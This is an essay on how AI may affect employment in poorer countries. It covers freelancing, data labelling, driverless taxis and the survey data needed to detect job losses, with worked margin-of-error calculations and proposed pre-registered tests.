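These percentages matter to a client who is deciding whether to try AI before hiring someone. Suppose that running the agent and checking its work costs $30, and that the client hires a freelancer if the result isn't good enough. The table shows how much the client saves on average by trying AI first:

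| Freelancer's price | AI succeeds 2.5% of the time | 15.8% | 41.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | −$25 | +$2 | +$53 |
| $50 | −$29 | −$22 | −$9 |

With these numbers, it became worthwhile during 2026 to try AI first on the $200 project, but it won't be worthwhile on the $50 project until AI succeeds 60 percent of the time. Low prices therefore protect freelancers in poorer countries for a while, even when they compete for the same clients as Americans. This protection is much weaker for work like logos, which a client can generate and judge in a minute.

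The index counts projects rather than dollars, so a success rate of 41.3 percent may overstate the share of income that freelancers could lose. The average project cost $633, much more than the median, because a few were very expensive. If the projects AI completed cost $200 on average, they would represent only 13 percent of the total value. Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that requires talking to the client, and work that is hard to judge quickly, such as the code behind a website. Freelancers can use the same agents to take on more projects, although the Bangladeshi interviews suggest that clients would soon demand part of the saving.

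But income could also fall by more than the index suggests, since clients can threaten to use AI and so pay less for projects that people still do. The index is a poor guide to demand for writers in particular, which had dropped by 2023, two years before the best agent completed even 3 percent of the index's projects.

It may be more useful as a warning for design and video work, which makes up much of the index. Job posts for video and animation grew by about a third relative to the rest of Upwork between early 2023 and early 2025, when agents could do almost none of this work. If agents are now replacing freelancers, these posts should start to fall in late 2026 or 2027, and workers in India and the United States should notice the drop at about the same time.

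### Labelling data for AI

AI has also created work in poorer countries. Developers need people to outline pedestrians in photographs, transcribe speech and judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Much of this work has gone to Kenya, India and the Philippines, where many people speak English and pay is low. India's software industry association estimated that about 70,000 Indians did this kind of work around 2020. In 2023 *The Washington Post* reported that at least 10,000 Filipinos worked on Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI.

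*Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) reports that Sama, OpenAI's contractor in Kenya, paid workers less than $2 an hour to help make ChatGPT safer. The jobs could still be better than the alternatives. In a study of people in Nairobi, those who received training and a place in Sama's hiring pool later had lower unemployment and higher earnings than those who received only the training.

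Simple labelling is easy to automate. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli found in 2023 that ChatGPT labelled short texts more accurately than workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, at about a thirtieth of the cost. As models improved, developers also needed people who could spot mistakes in a legal argument or a proof, which most general labellers can't do. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 general labellers and said it would hire many more specialists. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts for AI companies, said that year it paid them more than $85 an hour on average.

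Some of these experts live in India or Kenya, but American developers often want people who know American law or medicine. The new demand may therefore move towards rich countries as the old demand shrinks. Demand can also disappear suddenly. When Remotasks stopped operating in Kenya in March 2024, its workers there, who were not employees, lost their accounts with little warning.

### Ride-hailing and driverless taxis

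A translator in Dhaka can work for a client in Boston, but a ride-hailing driver has to be in the same city as the passenger. Ride-hailing therefore shows what happens when local wages and local customers determine how fast a technology spreads.

Uber started in San Francisco in 2010. It reached India and South Africa in 2013, Kenya in 2015 and Bangladesh in 2016, a delay of three to six years. Local companies sometimes moved faster. Ola, for example, was founded in India in 2010. Platforms had to adapt to places where few people had credit cards, so Uber began accepting cash in Hyderabad in 2015. In South-East Asia, Grab and Gojek put motorcycle taxis on their apps and had the same riders deliver meals and parcels.

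In American cities, Berger, Chen and Frey found that Uber's arrival lowered the hourly earnings of employed taxi drivers by about 10 percent but didn't reduce their number. In poorer countries, many of the drivers who joined ride-hailing apps had already worked informally, so the apps changed how they found passengers more than whether they had a job. In an ILO survey published in 2021, drivers for taxi apps in developing countries worked 65 hours a week on average.

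Driverless taxis could reverse this growth in driving jobs. By the end of 2025, they were carrying paying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and a few other American cities, in several Chinese cities including Wuhan and Beijing, and in Abu Dhabi. China, a middle-income country, got them at nearly the same time as the United States because it has its own developers and cheap electric cars. Baidu, which runs the service in Wuhan, says its latest vehicle costs less than $30,000.

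Elsewhere, low wages could delay driverless taxis for years. Suppose that sensors, maintenance and remote support add $20,000 a year to the cost of a taxi that would otherwise need two drivers. The company would save $50,000 a year in an American city if each driver cost $35,000, but lose $12,000 in Nairobi if each cost $4,000. The extra cost would have to fall by 60 percent for the company to break even there, which would take more than six years if it halved every five. Driverless cars also can't weave through traffic like motorcycle taxis.

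If driverless taxis spread to cities like Nairobi before they are cheaper than human drivers by this calculation, for example because a government subsidizes them, low wages protect drivers less than the break-even rule implies. If they don't arrive even after their costs have fallen far enough, the obstacle must be bad roads, regulation or a lack of investment.

Drivers from poorer countries may feel the effects sooner if they work abroad. Many taxi drivers in the Gulf states come from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh, so driverless taxis in Abu Dhabi could cut a family's income in Peshawar many years before any appear in Pakistan.

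## The data needed to follow AI's effects across countries

If driverless taxis in Abu Dhabi cost Pakistani drivers their jobs, Pakistan's statistics might show a fall in money sent home, but not the reason for it. To trace such a loss to AI, researchers need to know when AI became available, who uses it and for what, and how employment and earnings changed. The data become scarcer at each of these steps, and scarcer still in poorer countries:

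| | High-income countries | Middle-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Companies announce launches the same day | The same | The same, but surveys of internet access can be years old |
| Use by people | Official surveys, often yearly; Microsoft's quarterly estimates | Microsoft's estimates; official surveys in a few countries, such as Brazil | Microsoft's estimates for some countries |
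| Use by firms | Regular official surveys in the US and EU | One round of World Bank AI surveys in eight countries | No World Bank AI surveys yet |
| Employment | Monthly or quarterly surveys, payrolls, job adverts | From monthly surveys to yearly or rarer ones; job adverts | Quarterly surveys in Rwanda, rarer ones in many other countries; few adverts |
| Earnings | Surveys, payroll and tax records | Surveys, though some offices withhold the figures; records of formal jobs | Little on informal work |

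The usual standard for labour statistics is to publish quarterly figures within 90 days. Fotopoulou, Kejji and colleagues (2026), in *Eroding Participation in Labor Force Surveys*, found that most low-income countries and many emerging markets do not meet it. They also read IMF data assessments for 161 countries, in which staff mentioned gaps in labour data for 49 percent of low-income countries and 5 percent of advanced economies. The assessment form had no question about labour data, so the true shares are probably higher.

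Some countries outside the high-income group also run frequent labour force surveys. Rwanda interviews people throughout the year and produces quarterly estimates, according to the National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda's *Labour Force Survey* page. The OECD (2026) lists Colombia, Mexico and Türkiye, all upper-middle-income countries, among those with monthly surveys.

Surveys in rich countries are getting worse. Fotopoulou and colleagues found that response rates to labour force surveys fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points a year over a decade where answering is voluntary, but stayed roughly stable where it is compulsory. The share of American employers answering the main monthly payroll survey fell from 61 percent in April 2015 to 42.6 percent in March 2025. If firms cutting staff are less likely to answer, the survey will miss some of the cuts.

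Earnings data are the weakest. South Africa's quarterly survey collects them, but Statistics South Africa (2025) has left them out of almost all the public files since 2010. Fan and Nguyen estimate from how people use Claude that the time AI saves is worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of GDP, but this doesn't show whether workers, employers or customers benefit.

### Job categories that are too broad

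The international classification of occupations, ISCO, has 436 occupations at its most detailed, four-digit level. The ILO tables that Murugan and colleagues used report only the two-digit level, which combines these occupations into about 40 groups. One group includes call-centre agents, bank tellers and hotel receptionists. If agents are a fifth of the group and a tenth of them lose their jobs, employment in the group falls by 2 percent, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a bad tourist season.

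Gmyrek and colleagues' exposure estimates cover 135 countries, which account for 67 percent of world employment. Only 50 countries had individual-level data with four-digit occupations. Even two-digit figures are missing for China, Canada and Saudi Arabia, and China probably makes up most of the employment not covered.

Data on what people do in their jobs are even scarcer. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) lists the United States, Italy and Germany among the few countries that regularly update detailed task data. The World Bank's STEP surveys, the main source for poorer countries, cover only urban areas, are at least ten years old and have many missing answers.

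### What a survey of 20,000 workers can detect

Suppose a country surveys 20,000 workers in each round and 3 percent of them are clerks, or 600 people. Even if the true number of clerks stays the same, one round might include 620 by chance and the next 585. The standard error of the count is √(600 × 0.97), or about 24 people. A comparison of two separate samples contains the chance error of both, which multiplies this by √2. Statisticians usually treat a change as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors:

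1.96 × √2 × 24 / 600 = 0.11, or 11 percent

In the study that AMRO featured, rich countries' adverts for replaceable jobs fell by 5.8 percent relative to other adverts. If the number of clerks fell by the same percentage, from 600 to 565, this survey couldn't distinguish the fall from chance.

Real surveys are usually less precise, because interviewers visit clusters of neighbouring households, and neighbours often have similar jobs. The last column of the table assumes that clustering doubles the variance:

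| Comparison | Clerks in each period | Margin of error | With clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round with the next | 600 | 11% | 16% |
| Four rounds with the next four | 2,400 | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| Eight rounds with the next eight, or one round with the next in eight countries | 4,800 | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| One round with the next, same people in both | 600 | 4.4% | 6.2% |

A survey will miss a fall equal to its margin of error about half the time. To detect a 5.8 percent fall four times in five, the country would need to survey about 150,000 workers in each period, or twice as many if the sample is clustered. It could reach that number by pooling rounds if each round interviews different people, but with quarterly rounds it would have to compare one two-year period with the next. Pooling countries is faster but gives only their average. If clerical employment fell by 5.8 percent in one of eight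 equally large samples and stayed the same in the others, the average fall would be 0.7 percent.

Interviewing the same people twice, as in the last row, is much more efficient. The example assumes that 90 people leave clerical jobs between rounds and 90 others enter them. The clerks who stay are in both counts, so only the 180 who move contribute chance error. But if the office codes the same job as clerical in one round and managerial in the next, the data will show a move that didn't happen. The survey also has to follow people without jobs, or it will miss the graduates whom nobody hired.

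All of this assumes that employment falls as much as adverts did, which would take years. If employers replace a fifth of their clerks each year and cut that hiring by 5.8 percent, the number of clerks falls by only 1.2 percent in the first year. Detecting a fall that small with separate samples would require more than 3.5 million workers per round. Counting only recent recruits wouldn't help, because the original survey would include about 120 of them, with a margin of error of 25 percent.

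### Questions to add to existing surveys

Better monitoring would need several kinds of data, most of which already exist somewhere: AI questions in labour force and business surveys, occupations coded to four digits, surveys that follow the same workers over time, payroll or social-insurance records, services exports by type, and usage data from AI companies.

Canada added AI questions to its Labour Force Survey in September. According to Statistics Canada's *Labour Market Indicators* (2026), people report how often they use generative AI in their main job and for what share of their tasks, and those who don't use it report why. Researchers can compare the answers with people's occupations and hours, which the survey also records. However, one household member answers for everyone and may not know how often a spouse uses ChatGPT at work.

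A country with an outsourcing industry should also ask whether a worker mainly serves customers abroad, which job titles don't show.

Survey questions about AI use need the same wording in every country. ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence* (2025), by an expert group at the UN's telecommunications agency, gives examples of how much the wording varies. Brazil asks about use in the last three months, Colombia about the last twelve, Britain about the last month, and Austria asks whether people have ever used AI. Someone who tried ChatGPT once, six months ago, would count as a user in Colombia and Austria but not in Brazil or Britain. The group recommends asking about specific activities or areas of life, because many people don't know what counts as AI. Brazil's question, for example, names the AI assistant inside WhatsApp.

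Estimates from business surveys differ even more. The US Census Bureau found that about 17.5 percent of American businesses used AI in early 2026, according to *UN Handbook on Household Surveys, World Bank Conference on Survey Measurement* (2026). But a survey that asked firms in four rich countries identical questions found that roughly 70 percent had adopted it, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. The paper on that survey, *Firm Data on AI* (2026) by Yotzov and colleagues, notes that recent estimates of adoption differ more than tenfold. Comparing two countries therefore means little unless the same kinds of firms answered the same questions.

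The World Bank has run follow-up surveys on AI in nine countries, none of them low-income: India, Jordan, Kenya, Malaysia, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand, Türkiye and the United States (World Bank Enterprise Surveys, *Data Updates*, 2026). In India, interviewers telephoned 1,355 of the 10,479 firms from the main survey in March and April 2026 (World Bank, 2026). They asked about AI and jobs, and researchers can link each firm's answers to what it reported earlier.

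The Indian follow-up excludes unregistered firms and those with fewer than five employees. It includes software and accounting firms, but its list of industries leaves out banks and call centres, which is a serious omission for a study of outsourcing. Call centres are missing because the international classification of industries puts them under business support services.

The samples are also small. The World Bank (2026) interviewed 1,024 firms for Kenya's main survey in 2025. In a sample that size, a rise in the share of firms using AI agents from 10 percent in one round to 12 percent in the next would be within the margin of error. Main surveys can also be many years apart: Bangladesh's two most recent are from 2013 and 2022. Short telephone rounds every year would provide data between main surveys and cost less than repeating the full survey. In low-income countries, a good place to begin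 would be the panels that the World Bank released in December, which include firms in Mali, Togo and Ethiopia.

### Records that governments and companies already hold

Social-insurance and payroll records have no sampling error for the jobs they cover, and researchers have used them to study robots in Colombia and chatbots in Denmark. The records leave out informal jobs, but this matters less for clerks than for most workers, because many clerks work for banks, ministries and large companies. Where the records don't include occupations, governments could ask employers to report each new employee's occupation at registration.

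*Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026) lists no payroll or social-insurance records. Many of the most important datasets it lists are private. The job adverts belong to Lightcast, a data company, and the web traffic figures to Semrush, so a ministry in Nairobi that wants to check the results for Kenya has to buy the data or get permission. The data were also fairly old when the package came out in August 2026. The web traffic series ended in May 2025 and the South Asian job adverts in September 2025.

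The package also shows that it is hard to tell which employers have foreign customers. To identify affiliates of multinationals in South Asia, the World Bank's researchers used a small AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to infer who owned firms from their names. To find suppliers with foreign customers, they matched names in the job adverts to similar names in a commercial database and checked the matches by hand. Any mistakes would make connected and local firms look more alike, so the true difference in hiring could be larger than the published one. Tax or export records that identify the seller would be more reliable.

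National export figures can help if they separate types of service. If a country reports call-centre work together with consulting and other business services, growth in consulting could hide a fall in call-centre revenue. Nayyar and colleagues downloaded their services trade data in March 2026 and used figures for 2024. Central banks could collect quarterly figures from the largest exporters on their call-centre, back-office and software exports and the number of people they employ.

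AI companies have the best records of AI use, but each has records only of its own customers. Microsoft's estimates cover 19 products, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, according to Murugan and colleagues. But the estimates start from device records, which show one user when three people in a household use ChatGPT on the same phone. OpenAI publishes its country data as ranks, which don't show whether the tenth-ranked country uses ChatGPT slightly less than the ninth or half as much.

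At a summit in New Delhi in February, leading AI companies and several Indian ones agreed to publish anonymized statistics on how people use their systems, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). ThePrint reports that the companies are to publish them by the next AI summit, either directly or through international efforts. The commitment is voluntary, and a company could meet it with figures too general to help researchers study jobs.

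An international body could combine the companies' figures. This would help most in the poorest countries, where the World Bank found too few Claude conversations to analyse. Suppose that privacy rules forbid publishing a breakdown of fewer than 200 conversations, and three companies each have 100 from Mali in their samples. No company could publish its own breakdown for Mali, but the international body could publish one covering all 300 conversations. Companies that study a sample of their conversations could also include a larger share of those from countries with few users.

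The most useful addition would be data on businesses that build AI into their own software, broken down by the business's country and industry and by broad category of task, such as customer support. If American banks' use of AI for customer support doubled and hiring in Manila fell six months later, researchers would have much better evidence of a connection than data on chatbot use in the Philippines can give them.

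### How to tell a late effect from no effect

To test the claim that AI will affect jobs in poorer countries later than in richer ones, researchers would have to publish in advance which jobs they will follow, in which countries, and by what date they expect a change. Otherwise, anyone who holds this view can explain every year without an effect by saying that it is still too early.

Because AI use may grow more slowly than expected, it would be better to count from when a country's use reaches a certain level than to rely on a fixed date alone. When the study of job adverts in 84 countries ended, about 23 percent of working-age people in the Global North used AI. If jobs respond to use in the same way everywhere, a gap of about 6 percent should appear in a middle-income country's adverts soon after use there reaches 23 percent. AI use in Thailand was 13.4 percent in the second quarter of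 2026. At the Global South's recent pace, it would reach 23 percent around the middle of 2029.

The table gives a possible test for each order. The dates are rough, and researchers with better data could improve on them:

| Order | Jobs to follow | Where | When a change should appear | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich countries first | Data-entry and bookkeeping clerks at firms with local customers | Thailand, Mexico, Türkiye | Within a year of AI use reaching 23%, so by about mid-2030 in Thailand | A fall well before then, or none by then |
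| Service exporters early | Call-centre agents with foreign customers, compared with agents with local ones | Philippines, India | By the end of 2028, after many current contracts have come up for renewal | Hiring changes equally in both groups |
| Losses before gains | Clerks' jobs and pay, compared with shop assistants' and drivers' earnings | Rwanda, Senegal | Between 2027 and 2031 | Shop assistants and drivers gain first |

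The last test is the hardest to carry out. If clerks are 1 percent of workers, a survey of 20,000 has a margin of error of almost 20 percent, so researchers would need employers' records or several years of pooled surveys. They would also need to know which shop assistants and drivers use AI, because earnings can rise for other reasons, such as a good harvest.

Researchers should choose the list of occupations before they analyze the data, because exposure measures differ on which jobs are at risk. In the ILO's comparison, the correlation between exposure and wages ranges from −0.56 for one measure to 0.54 for another, so the jobs rated as most exposed tend to be low-paid under the first measure and well-paid under the second. Someone who tries 20 unrelated lists of occupations has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one effect that is significant at the 5 percent level, even if AI has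 had none.

Researchers should also keep the same countries in each income group over time, because countries such as the Philippines move between groups. The *World Development Report* uses several editions of the World Bank's income classification in different charts. Researchers should also save a copy of the figures as first published, because a revision to employment data could change the date on which a decline seems to begin. Kenny and Yang found that the figure for Argentina's steel consumption in 2010 differed between yearbooks published in 2011, 2015 and 2017.

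A statistically insignificant result is informative only if the margin of error is small. Suppose adverts for clerks in Thailand fall by 1 percent relative to adverts for other jobs, with a margin of error of 8 points. The true change could be anything from a 9 percent fall to a 7 percent rise, a range that includes the effect found in rich countries. With a margin of 3 points, the largest plausible fall is 4 percent, and researchers could conclude that the effect is smaller than in rich countries.

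If that were the result a year after AI use in Thailand had reached 23 percent, slow adoption would no longer be a good explanation. The reason might instead be low wages, or that people use AI mainly for schoolwork. Asking the questions that Canada now asks about AI at work would help to tell which. If use never reached 23 percent, the absence of job losses would be no evidence about what happens once Thai firms adopt AI.
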